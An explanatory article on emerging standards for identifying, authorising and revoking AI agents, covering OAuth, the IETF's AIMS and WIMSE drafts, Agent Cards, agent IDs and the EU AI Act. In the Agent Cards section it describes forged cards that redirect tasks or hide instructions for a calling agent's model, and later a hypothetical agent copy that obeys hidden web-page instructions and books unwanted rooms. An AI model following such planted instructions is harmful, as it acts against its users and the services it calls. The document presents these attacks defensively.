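# Standards for identifying, authorising and stopping AI agents

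## AI agents, and how technical standards come about

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts through other software until it has finished a task. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to read, an agent sends requests to airlines, banks, databases and other programs. Those services need a way to check which program is calling, whom it is acting for and what it is permitted to do. The person or company behind the agent needs a way to limit it and stop it. Since the early 2020s, standards bodies, industry groups and individual engineers have proposed technical rules to meet these needs. Most of the proposals reuse existing standards for ordinary software, and many are still drafts.

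Definitions of an agent differ in their details. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, identifies agents by their ability to act on decisions that the model makes while it is running. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mechanical definition, in which an agent is a workload that goes back and forth between a language model and a set of tools until it reaches a terminating condition. A workload is a running piece of software that needs its own identity to reach other systems.

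### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a three-day trip to Lisbon for at most $600. In the scheme of Kasselman and colleagues the work runs like this:

1. The user sends the request. (A scheduled job or another agent could send it instead.)
2. The agent passes the model its context: the request, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and, on later rounds, the results so far.
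3. The model returns output from which the agent can select a tool, here a flight search for the chosen dates.
4. The agent calls that tool.
5. The tool returns a result, say a list of flights of which the cheapest costs $340. The agent adds the list to the context and goes back to step 2.
6. Once the model's output or the agent's own code marks the task as finished, the agent reports back to the user.

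On the next rounds the agent buys the flight and turns to the hotel. It could search for rooms itself, but a tool can also be another agent. In this example, the first agent starts a second one and tells it to find a room for the remaining $260. The second agent runs the same loop, making its own calls to a model and requests to hotel websites. The user has never dealt with this agent and may not know that it exists.

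The model produces text, and the surrounding program turns it into a request to the airline, so engineers can put checks in that program, or at the airline, without changing the model. But they cannot list the requests beforehand. South contrasts this with older software, where a click on a button is a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent has to work out the user's wishes from free text, and sometimes from images or a forwarded email thread. The instruction "at most $600", for example, doesn't specify, in a form that a machine could check, whether the limit includes a city tax that the hotel adds at the desk.

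### Four questions about one agent

To keep an agent under control, engineers have to decide how to establish who is acting, what the agent may do, how to withdraw that permission, and how to stop the agent while it is running. A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others.

Even if the airline can verify beyond doubt that a request comes from this agent, working for this user, it still does not know whether the user has allowed a purchase, or up to what amount. If the user has instead given the agent her airline password, the agent can do everything she can, and the airline cannot see that an agent is involved. According to South, this is common practice, and services often log an agent's calls and the user's own in the same way, so that nobody can work out afterwards who did what.

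Suppose the user changes her mind after the first agent has bought the flight, and withdraws its permission to spend. The agent keeps running and consulting the model, and if one hotel site refuses it, it may well try another. The second agent may have its own permission, which her withdrawal doesn't affect. If she instead shuts down the first agent's program, its permission stays valid until it expires or someone cancels it, and a thief who has copied it may be able to use it. The second agent keeps searching, and she still has a flight to Lisbon but no hotel.

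Work on these problems is uneven. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consulted industry for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked about identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and revoking an agent's keys, but not about halting an agent that is already running.

### OAuth

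Much of the newer work builds on OAuth, a widely used framework that lets a person give software access to an account without handing over the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, defines four roles. The resource owner is the user who has the account, the client is the application that wants to use it, the resource server is the service that holds it, and the authorisation server grants permission. The client requests access, preferably by sending the user to the authorisation server, where she logs in and approves. The client receives a grant as evidence of her approval, authenticates itself to the authorisation server and exchanges the grant for an access token, a digital pass with a limited scope and lifetime. It then presents the token to the resource server, which checks it and serves the request. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's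 photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer logs in only with a server that the photo site trusts, so the printing service never sees her password. Without OAuth, the printing service would have stored her password and had full access to her account, and she could have revoked that access only by changing the password, which would also have locked out every other application using it.

In the trip example, the traveller is the user, the agent is the client and the airline's booking system is the resource server. OAuth fits this case well because Hardt's definition of a client covers any application, whatever it runs on, but the fit is not exact. Each service decides what its own scopes mean, so the 2012 standard offers no common way to write "at most $600". OAuth also does not establish who a user is. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) stress in the draft successor, *The OAuth 2.1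 Authorization Framework*, that OAuth is an authorisation protocol and that authenticating users requires an addition such as OpenID Connect, which engineers built on top of OAuth.

Hardt and colleagues also note that the authorisation server can apply its policy once, when it issues the token, and the resource server then only has to check that the token is valid. This saves work but makes the permission harder to withdraw. Okta, which sells identity software, documents a "kill switch" for AI agents. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorisation server by hand, because misbehaviour does not trigger the switch automatically. The agent then keeps running but cannot obtain new tokens. The tokens it already holds work until they expire, unless the administrator revokes those as well.

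### Who writes the standards

No single body sets technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies and jointly publish many of their computing standards, including those on AI. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open community of engineers who write internet protocols, including OAuth. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does similar work for the web. The OpenID Foundation concentrates on login and identity, and maintains OpenID Connect. Europe has three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which sometimes write standards at the European Commission's request to support a law. NIST is a US government agency, and much of what it publishes for industry is advice.

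Industry consortia such as OASIS and the Linux Foundation also produce standards, as do single companies. The AI company Anthropic developed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a specification for connecting language models to outside tools. South ranks it first in adoption among protocols of its kind, and notes that its initial design had no authentication. A protocol that does not have to pass through a committee can spread quickly, even if it has a security flaw.

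Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. At the IETF, for example, the AI Preferences group is working on a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but not on authenticating the programs that collect it. Another group, Web Bot Auth, is working on that. South is more worried about duplication, but among vendors rather than standards bodies. If each company builds its own identity system for agents, developers will have to integrate with each one and defend several security models at once.

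### From draft to standard

Engineers and journalists use the word "standard" loosely, so a document they call one may still be an early draft. At the IETF, the first stage is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can write. Drafts have no formal status, according to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts*. A draft expires after six months if nobody updates it. If a working group adopts a draft, the original authors lose formal control of the wording, according to the IETF's *Handling and Adoption of I-Ds by WGs* (2020), which is itself only a draft. The Internet Engineering Steering Group can later approve the text as a Proposed Standard, which is then published as an RFC, a numbered document in a permanent series.

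*The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft restatement of the IETF's rules, requires a Proposed Standard to be stable and well reviewed, but usually doesn't require evidence that anyone has built or run it. The top step, Internet Standard, does require such evidence, but the vast majority of documents never get past Proposed Standard, as the IETF's *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* noted in 2011. RFCs labelled Informational or Experimental are outside this track and are "not Internet Standards in any sense" (Salz and Bradner, 2026).

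Standards drafts advance at very different speeds. Kasselman and colleagues posted the last individual version of their draft in July 2026, and by 9 September the IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. OAuth 2.1 has taken longer. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2020) posted the first working-group version in July 2020, and version 16, of September 2026, is still a draft. The working group planned to send it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026. Developers are already using the unfinished draft. Booth and colleagues note that the MCP specification follows it.

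Other bodies have their own approval stages, some stricter than others. W3C lets informal Community Groups publish reports, but forbids anyone to cite them as W3C standards. ISO opens a project only if a simple majority of the committee's participating members agree and at least five of them nominate experts. Each of the last two drafts then needs a two-thirds majority of those members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. At the OpenID Foundation, members vote on specifications, with a low quorum of 20%. Jordan, in *OpenID Federation 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, reported that 105 of 425 members (24.7%) voted.

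| Body | First text | Later drafts | Published standard | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Individual Internet-Draft | Working-group Internet-Draft | Proposed Standard, then Internet Standard | Internet Engineering Steering Group |
| W3C | Community Group report (optional) | Working Draft, Candidate Recommendation | Recommendation | W3C, after review by its members |
| ISO | New work item proposal | Working draft, committee draft, draft and final draft International Standard | International Standard | National standards bodies |
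| OpenID Foundation | Working-group draft | Implementer's Draft | Final Specification | The Foundation's members |

### Standards, guidance and law

Adherence to even a finished internet standard is voluntary, according to Salz and Bradner. In practice, a company follows one because its customers, its partners or a contract call for it. Kasselman and colleagues write that agents "MUST be uniquely identified", which can be misread as a command. The requirement applies only to those who want to conform, and the draft containing it was intended only for Informational status.

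Guidance imposes even fewer requirements. NIST's planned practice guide for agents will show example set-ups with commercial products, and Booth and colleagues leave each organisation to assess its own risks. A law, by contrast, binds even people who never agreed to it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Such laws tend to set an aim without specifying the method, which a standard may then supply.

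### What engineers had before agents

Most of the parts that today's proposals reuse already existed around 2020 to 2022. OAuth 2.0 had been in use since 2012. Companies gave programs service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person. Software that starts and stops automatically in data centres could use workload identity, notably the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), which gives each program a short-lived cryptographic credential instead of a stored password. Factories had standards for the emergency-stop buttons on machines.

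Nobody designed any of these for language-model agents. A service account suits a program that does the same few things every night. SPIFFE works where an organisation controls the machines and can check what is running on them, but South doubts that it would work for agents that operate across several organisations. An emergency stop is designed for a machine in a known place.

People disagree about how much of this needs replacing. According to the minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Pieter Kasselman told a WIMSE meeting in June 2026 that "AI is software" and that the work does not start from scratch. He wanted new standards only for the missing pieces. South holds that agents differ fundamentally from earlier software because they adapt as they go and behave differently from one run to the next. The two positions are closer than they sound. South grants that OAuth works well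 when one organisation runs both the agent and its tools and the user is present, and Kasselman and colleagues set out partly to find the gaps. South identifies gaps when an agent crosses into another organisation's systems, carries on after the user has left, or hands part of the job to another agent. An agent booking the trip to Lisbon could easily do all three.

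## What exactly gets an identity: model, software, running copy or user

When an AI agent requests a room in Lisbon through a hotel's website, a language model has chosen the action and an agent program has sent the request. That program is one running copy among perhaps thousands, and a company operates the copy for a traveller who wants the room. Each of these could have its own identifier, and engineers do not always mean the same one by "the agent's identity".

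### Five candidates

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the model, the configured agent and the running process, because a method that identifies one of them often fails for another. Engineers can identify a model by a hash, a short string computed from its weights (the numbers produced by training). But all agents built on the same release share that hash, so *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes it as only a partial identifier. Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but a card does not prove that a particular agent runs that model.

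The agent software is the program plus its standing instructions, tools and credentials. A developer or an attacker can change any of these without touching the model. Otsuka and colleagues locate most identity-related weaknesses at this level. A running copy, or instance, is one session or process of that software. Unlike the software and its running copies, the deploying organisation and the user are people or companies that a court can hold responsible.

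What should get an identity depends on why someone wants to identify the agent. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives liability as perhaps the most compelling reason, such as when an agent books a trip that exceeds the budget. Services also want to block malicious requests, and they could offer agents more efficient ways to get information and pay. Some also have a commercial motive, because an agent that compares prices and buys never sees an advertisement. Flanagan adds that some of these purposes may not require identifying the agent.

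| Candidate | Typical identifier | Main purpose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Hash of the weights, model name | Security: recognising models with known weaknesses | Which agent used the model |
| Agent software | OAuth client ID | Better service; admitting or blocking a whole product | Which copy acted |
| Running instance | Session or process identifier | Incident tracing; blocking one faulty copy | Who is responsible for it |
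| Deploying organisation | Company name, internet domain | Liability; finding someone who can shut the agent down | Which user it acted for |
| User | Account, legal name | Liability; payment and refunds | Whether the agent followed instructions |

Lawyers disagree about whether only people and companies should be liable for what AI agents do. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) define "thin" identity as a link between each AI action and a responsible human, similar to the rules that require banks to know their customers. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties can deter the systems themselves. This is because a careful user often cannot predict or watch everything an agent does, just as an employer cannot prevent every crime by an employee. They propose a new kind of company,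 owned by humans and run by AI systems, that could hold property and be sued. Their argument depends on agents responding to legal penalties and on the goals inside each company becoming coherent over time. Other scholars, such as Jack Balkin, hold that the law only has to allocate rights and duties among humans. The technical proposals made so far would, at most, link an AI's actions to a responsible human.

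### "IDs for AI Systems"

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance, defined roughly as one user's chat session and its history. The proposal is modelled on an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and leads to its maintenance record. Each ID would contain a unique identifier and a set of attributes. The paper suggests starting with the system card (the developer's account of a system's abilities and risks), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

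An API token, an existing identifier that a program presents to use a service, usually identifies a user or device to that service alone. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends films and products across many websites, then malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam. Each forum can block the agent's token, but the agent can continue elsewhere. If it presented the same ID everywhere, the forums could all report that ID to the deployer, who could investigate and shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the deployer responds. In another of their scenarios, a user directs several agents to make scam calls, and the police trace the calls through linked IDs. Here they claim only that the IDs would save time, since investigators could probably also trace the calls through internet addresses.

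The website, person or other agent dealing with the instance would check the ID first, and auditors or regulators might check it later from records. For the recipient to rely on it, four things have to hold:

- The ID arrived unaltered.
- The stated author really issued it.
- It belongs to this instance and not to another.
- The recipient trusts the author.

Encrypted connections, digital signatures and methods for binding a claim to a piece of content could handle the first three. Chan and colleagues do not address whether the author can be trusted or whether the attributes are accurate, so a valid ID could still contain false information. They note that as of April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card.

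Deployers and users may see little reason to present IDs voluntarily. Governments could require banks to ask agents for IDs before large transfers, and services could limit how many requests an agent without an ID may send. Web browsers did something similar when they began warning users about sites without a secure connection. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials, especially where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

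They also describe ways the scheme could fail. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no deployer to issue an ID. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session and so escape the history attached to the old ID, or lend an ID to someone else. People may also ignore IDs, as many ignore signs that a website is untrustworthy.

### What engineers have built since

Later projects have mostly taken up one part of this design. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a permanent number and a public page, and its record should include the base model, its version and the human operator. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a directory that indexes agents by what they can do and protects its entries with cryptographic signatures. Neither project gives every session an ID.

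What to put in an ID is still an open question. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) asks when an ID should link to the user, and whether anyone who has an agent's identifier should be allowed to contact it. In 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry which metadata an agent's identity needs, and whether that metadata should be fixed or change with the task. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID, which sells identity software, recommends a long-lived identity tied to hardware, software and an owner, with short-lived permissions issued separately. This is nearly the opposite of giving each chat session its own ID, though an organisation could use both.

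Practice is well behind the proposals. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A service that receives a shared key cannot tell which agent sent it, let alone which copy of that agent.

### Agent Cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another and includes a machine-readable description of an agent, called an Agent Card. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reports that the maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and that the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, in August.

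An A2A agent card is a file that describes an agent that accepts work, published at a fixed location on the agent's internet domain. If a hotel chain runs a booking agent, the chain publishes the card and the traveller's agent reads it. The card gives the hotel no information about who is calling. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required and optional fields, most of which contain unverified statements by the publisher.

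| Field | What it asserts | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description, version | What the agent is and which release it runs | Nobody |
| Provider (optional) | Which organisation offers it | Nobody, unless the caller investigates |
| Skills | Which tasks it can do, with tags and optional examples | Nobody; the caller uses them to choose an agent |
| Capabilities, input and output modes | Which protocol features and data formats it supports | The caller, by trying them |
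| Supported interfaces | Where to connect and in which protocol version | The caller learns whether the address works, not who owns it |
| Security schemes (optional) | How a caller has to authenticate | The agent's server applies them to callers |
| Signatures (optional) | That the card has not changed since the key's holder signed it | The caller, if its developer has switched checking on |

Ghumare describes two attacks that use false cards, both identified by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. In the other, the attacker hides instructions in the card's description, which the calling agent then passes to its own model. A signature helps against the copied card if the caller knows which key belongs to the real hotel chain, but it does not help if the publisher is the attacker,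 because anyone can sign a card with their own key. Ghumare therefore treats the decision to trust an organisation as separate from checking its signature. The signature check itself is often missing. In the agent framework AG2, for example, signing and checking are both opt-in, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

### Names and directories

A caller must already know an agent's domain to fetch its card from the fixed location. A2A has no standard registry for looking up agents. In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) propose one modelled on the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses. An ANS name combines a protocol, an agent ID, a capability, a provider, a version and an optional extra label. A hotel agent's name might contain "a2a", "roomFinder", "hotelBooking", "LisbonHotels" and "v2.1".

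Unlike the publisher of an Agent Card, an applicant to ANS must be checked by someone else. A registration authority validates the applicant's identity, including the legal entity behind it, and checks the submitted information against the registry's rules. A certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties the name to a cryptographic key. When a caller looks up the name, the service verifies the agent's signature and certificate before returning an address. If the registration authority does its job, the provider part of the name is fairly well supported. The capability is harder to verify. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could prove their abilities with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof cannot show that an agent will pick a good hotel.

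*NANDA Adaptive Resolver* (2025) also proposes hierarchical names, but leaves out protocol, version and security details, which are settled at lookup. An agent would keep its name through an upgrade, whereas an ANS name changes with the version number. A regular customer would probably prefer the stable name, but an investigator who needs to know which version was running would have to get that from another record.

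The IETF has not chosen a scheme. At an OAuth meeting in June 2026, participants suggested leaving discovery to a separate proposed effort called DAWN, according to the IETF's minutes.

### Registration and disclosure in the EU

The EU's AI Act identifies systems and the companies that supply them. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, must generally register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. One entry covers every copy of the system. Booking trips is not a listed high-risk use, so the agent in the Lisbon example would probably not appear in the database.

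Article 50 of the Act applies more widely. Providers must ensure that people who deal directly with an AI system are told so, unless it is obvious. If the agent phones a hotel, the receptionist should be told that the caller is an AI system. The duty does not apply when the agent sends a request to the hotel's booking software, because it is not dealing with a person. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who knows they are dealing with AI may still not know which system it is.

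Otsuka and colleagues give August 2026 as the date from which Article 50 applies. The 2024 text set the same month for most high-risk duties, including registration, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the listed uses to as late as December 2027, so registration may start later. Neither duty settles who is liable for an agent's mistake. Otsuka and colleagues note that the Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate.

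### A thousand copies, a new model, a second agent

In November 2026 the IETF's OAuth and workload identity groups held a joint session in San Francisco. Flanagan reports that they discussed OAuth's long-standing imprecision about whether a client identifier stands for a piece of software or for one running instance of it.

This rarely mattered with ordinary applications, but agent platforms run many sessions under one registration. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, an individual Internet-Draft, that services see only the platform's client ID, so every session looks like the same party. The draft adds an identifier for each instance. An "attester", typically the platform's own control software, would issue the identifier and keep it the same for as long as the instance exists. The identifier must not be derived from a cryptographic key, so that the audit record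 still makes sense after the platform replaces the key.

Suppose a travel company runs a thousand identical copies of its booking agent. One of them reads a web page with hidden instructions and starts reserving rooms that nobody wants. All the copies have the same model hash and client ID, so a hotel can block either all of them or none. An instance identifier would let the hotel block only that copy. If the fault lies in the model, however, the hotel needs the shared identifier to find the other 999. The hotel therefore needs both kinds of identifier, and it has to trust the travel company not to give a blocked copy a new instance identifier. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of a copy without tying it to particular hardware.

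Counting the copies is even harder for thick identity. Arbel and colleagues ask whether an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself is one agent or eighteen, and say the answer depends on the copies' goals. If all the copies pursue the same goal, punishing one will not deter the rest. The hotel can stop the false bookings without answering this question.

Suppose the company switches to a new model after the agent has bought the $340 flight but before it searches for hotels. Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier with one part for the system, which would change whenever the underlying model changes, and one for the instance. In McGuinness's draft, the instance keeps its identifier, and a separate, optional field names the main model. If the main model changes, the attester has to issue fresh evidence before the agent can obtain more tokens. A token issued earlier may still name the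 old model, and the agent may use other models for individual steps without any update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends new attestation when the model changes, and counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as a material change. Keeping the instance identifier seems better for tracing an incident because the purchase and the search stay in one record, provided the record also shows when the model changed.

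When the first agent starts a second one to find the hotel, the second needs its own ID so that the hotel can tell their actions apart. Chan and colleagues would link the two IDs so that an investigator could trace the second agent to the first and then to the user. The link is easy to lose if the agents run at different companies and one company does not issue IDs. McGuinness's draft has each agent present its own evidence, which becomes part of a delegation chain. The hotel may need much less than the whole chain, but it has to know whether the second agent may spend the remaining $260 and whom to contact if something goes wrong.

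### Linking a person's activities

Chan and colleagues see an advantage in IDs that can follow an agent across services, but the privacy objection is to this same feature. If an airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site all receive the same identifier, they can combine their records, much as advertisers use cookies to track people across websites. Using an agent may also reveal more than browsing does. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Her visits to airline websites alone would reveal none of these details.

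Chan and colleagues warn that even if an ID leaves out the user's name, the times and details of an agent's actions can be enough to identify the user. The deployer may also keep a database that links IDs to accounts, which attackers could steal or a government could demand. Chan and colleagues also worry that services would rank users by the records attached to their agents and unfairly refuse some of them.

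Flanagan replies that a service can often establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The hotel has to know that someone with a valid means of payment has approved up to $260, but it doesn't need this information for a room search. SpruceID recommends two techniques that fit this approach. With selective disclosure, an issuer signs a credential containing several facts, and the holder reveals only the ones a service needs, in a form the service can still verify. With pairwise identifiers, the agent uses a different identifier at each service, so the airline and the hotel cannot match their records by comparing identifiers. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), an Internet-Draft, applied selective disclosure to A2A, but a newer draft has replaced it.

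These techniques make incidents harder to trace. If every forum in Chan and colleagues' spam example sees a different identifier, the forums cannot tell that they are dealing with the same agent. The deployer can if it keeps a list connecting the identifiers, but keeping that list recreates the sensitive database. A reasonable compromise is to give services separate identifiers and have the deployer reveal the connection only under a legal order, though this requires trust in the deployer. It also cannot hide information that the transaction requires, such as the traveller's name, which the airline still needs for the ticket.

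## Proving an agent's identity inside an organisation

Any program that knows an agent's identifier can send it, so a service that receives one needs evidence that the sender is that agent. This evidence is easiest to provide when one organisation operates the agent, the machines it runs on and the services it calls. Suppose a travel company operates the booking agent from the Lisbon example, and the agent asks the company's own payment service to pay $340 for the flight. The company can inspect the agent when it starts and tell the payment service which evidence to accept.

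Kasselman and colleagues explain how to prove an agent's identity with existing and emerging standards. Their model, called an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), has layers that each depend on the ones below. The bottom layer is the agent's identifier. A credential ties the identifier to a cryptographic key, provisioning delivers the credential to the running agent and renews it, and authentication proves the agent's identity to a service. Authorisation and monitoring are the top layers. AIMS isn't a product, and a company could spread its layers over several pieces of software.

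### From individual draft to working-group draft

Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, traces the idea to an IETF meeting in Montreal. Each working group there was approaching agents differently, and new proposals repeatedly duplicated existing token formats and credential handling. He and Pieter Kasselman concluded that engineers already had most of the parts but no account of how to fit them together. Ni and Liu had similarly proposed using the workload identity group's methods for agents in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (October 2025).

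Kasselman and Lombardo began in January with *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), which covers the narrower case of agents that call each other. On 2 March, Kasselman and colleagues posted the broader draft, and at the next IETF meeting they asked which group should take it on. By June, engineers from OpenAI and Okta had joined as authors, and the wording in the abstract had changed from "a model" to "best practices".

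Most speakers at WIMSE's June meeting wanted the group to take on the work. But Justin Richer, one of the chairs, said the group had to finish existing documents before the IETF's leadership would let it take on more, according to the IETF's minutes. On 20 July in Vienna, the authors asked the group to adopt the draft, and Richer promised a formal call for adoption, according to that meeting's minutes. The group then adopted the draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

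AIMS depends on other documents that are also unfinished. The IETF's *Welcome and Chair Updates* (2026) shows that in July WIMSE's credentials draft was in last call, the final round of comments within a working group. The drafts on how to use those credentials were further behind, but the IETF's mailing-list archive shows that one of them, on signed web requests, had reached last call by September. SPIFFE, the older system that WIMSE builds on, is already widely used.

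### The identifier and the credential

Under AIMS every agent gets exactly one WIMSE identifier, a URI that is unique within a trust domain (roughly, the systems that accept identities from the same issuer). It may be a SPIFFE identifier, which has the form `spiffe://<trust-domain>/<path>`. The booking agent's might be:

`spiffe://travel.example/agents/booking/0417`

The company chooses the path, and nothing in the identifier is secret. The identifier has to stay the same for as long as the identity exists, because permissions and audit records refer to it.

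In this example, 0417 stands for one running copy, but it could be left out. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software running for a specific purpose, possibly as several instances. A company could therefore give all copies of its booking agent the same identifier.

The credential is tied to a pair of keys. The agent keeps the private key and signs messages with it, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to prove that it holds the private key whenever it uses the credential, a check called proof of possession. A thief who copies the credential cannot use it without the private key, whereas a bearer credential works for anyone who presents it.

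WIMSE has two credential formats. The Workload Identity Certificate uses X.509, the format that websites use for secure connections, and the Workload Identity Token (WIT) is a signed piece of data that travels with a message. At an earlier WIMSE meeting, a participant described the certificate as already in production and the token as more experimental, according to the IETF's minutes. SPIFFE has compatible versions of both and a third format, the JWT-SVID, which is a bearer credential. Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of format to each organisation. An organisation that picks the JWT-SVID relies on the credential's short lifetime to limit the damage from theft.

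### The booking agent starts and pays for a flight

With a WIT, the $340 payment could go as follows. The ten-minute lifetime is only an illustration, since AIMS does not set one.

1. The company's platform starts copy 0417 of the booking agent. The copy has no password or stored key.
2. A provisioning component gathers evidence about the copy, such as the machine it runs on, a hash of its program and its configuration. Kasselman and colleagues call this posture assessment.
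3. The component compares the evidence with the company's rules. If someone has altered the program, the copy gets no credential. Otherwise it receives a WIT that contains its identifier and public key and expires in ten minutes.
4. The model selects the flight, and the agent program turns this choice into a request to the payment service.
5. The program creates a Workload Proof Token for this one request, signs it with the private key and sends it along with the WIT.
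6. The payment service checks that an issuer it trusts has signed the WIT. It then uses the public key in the WIT to check the proof.
7. Before the ten minutes are up, the component assesses the copy again and issues a fresh WIT.

The WIT contains the agent's identifier. The proof token contains four main claims, each of which blocks a different misuse:

| Claim | Content | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
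| `aud` (audience) | The payment service | Someone presents the proof to a different service |
| `exp` (expiration) | A time shortly after signing | Someone saves the proof and uses it later |
| `jti` (token identifier) | A value that no other proof has | Someone sends the same proof twice |
| `wth` (WIT hash) | A hash of the agent's WIT | Someone attaches the proof to another WIT |

None of these four claims covers the amount. If the proof contains no others, an attacker inside the company's network could change $340 to $3,400 in transit without invalidating it. The agent can add hashes of other tokens, including one that records the transaction details.

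The strength of the procedure depends on the evidence used in step 2, and Kasselman and colleagues do not prescribe any particular kind. A company can demand measurements from a security chip or accept an operator's statement that the program is genuine, so two companies could both follow AIMS and offer very different levels of assurance.

They also say little about retiring an agent. Yaron Sheffer, a co-author of the credentials draft, raised this in a review of 3 June 2026 (quoted in full in Bu, 2026, *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*). He asked for a third phase, after first issue and renewal, in which the company stops renewing a retired agent's credentials. He also asked for a discussion of how long to keep the identifier on record, since an investigator may need to look it up after the agent is retired. The July version still lists only the first two phases.

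### Securing the connection or each message

The agent could also prove its identity once, when it opens a connection, using mutual TLS. Both sides present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key, whereas on an ordinary secure website only the site does. The payment service can then attribute everything that arrives over this connection to copy 0417, so the agent's developers don't have to sign individual requests.

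This doesn't work when a load balancer or gateway sits between the agent and the service, as is often the case in large companies. The gateway ends the agent's connection and opens a new one, so the payment service sees the gateway's certificate and has to rely on the gateway to identify the caller. Kasselman and colleagues say the caller's identity can also get lost on serverless platforms, where a cloud provider manages the machines.

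Proof that travels with the message survives these intermediaries. It can be the proof token or a WIMSE profile of HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. Under the profile, the agent signs the method, the target, a digest of the content and the WIT, so a gateway that changed the $340 would break the signature. Some gateways have good reason to rewrite a request's address. Sheffer and his co-authors therefore added a signed statement of the intended recipient that stays valid after the rewriting, according to the IETF's July minutes.

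Signed messages are vulnerable to replay because a signature is not tied to the connection it arrived on. Someone who captures a signed request can send it again. The service can prevent this by checking the recipient and the expiry time and by remembering which requests it has already seen, but a careless developer may leave these checks out. Replies are also vulnerable because the service does not have to sign them. A signed reply stops an attacker from forging "payment complete". At the July meeting, Jonathan Hoyland asked whether an attacker could strip the signature from a reply. Sheffer answered that each organisation has to decide whether to require signed replies.

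Many organisations use both methods. For the payment, a sensible combination would be mutual TLS on each leg of the route and an end-to-end signature over the content.

### API keys, passwords and the user's own account

Many developers skip all of this and give the agent an API key, a fixed string that a service accepts as proof of access. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern, a common solution that causes more trouble than it saves. The keys are bearer credentials, which means anyone who holds one can use it. They also usually stay valid for a long time, do not identify the caller and are hard to replace. If all copies of the booking agent share one key for the payment service, anyone who finds it can make payments, and the company has to update every copy of the agent to replace the key.

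*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes how these keys leak. Developers leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, often because a long-lived key is the fastest way to get a trial running. An API key also tends to give access to everything a service offers. Long-lived OAuth tokens can allow narrower access, but a thief can use them just as easily. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend securing OAuth tokens with an add-on called DPoP, which ties a token to its holder's key.

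Passwords are worse in that they make the agent look like a person. Fisher and Galluzzo, like South, find that people commonly give agents their logins. This makes it unclear who did what, which matters most in finance and health care, where organisations need proof that a particular party carried out a transaction. Within a company, SPIFFE and OAuth remove the need to share passwords. Sharing is harder to prevent among consumers, because a business such as an airline has no control over the agents its customers choose. Fisher and Galluzzo expect consumers to keep sharing passwords until the secure alternative is also easy to use.

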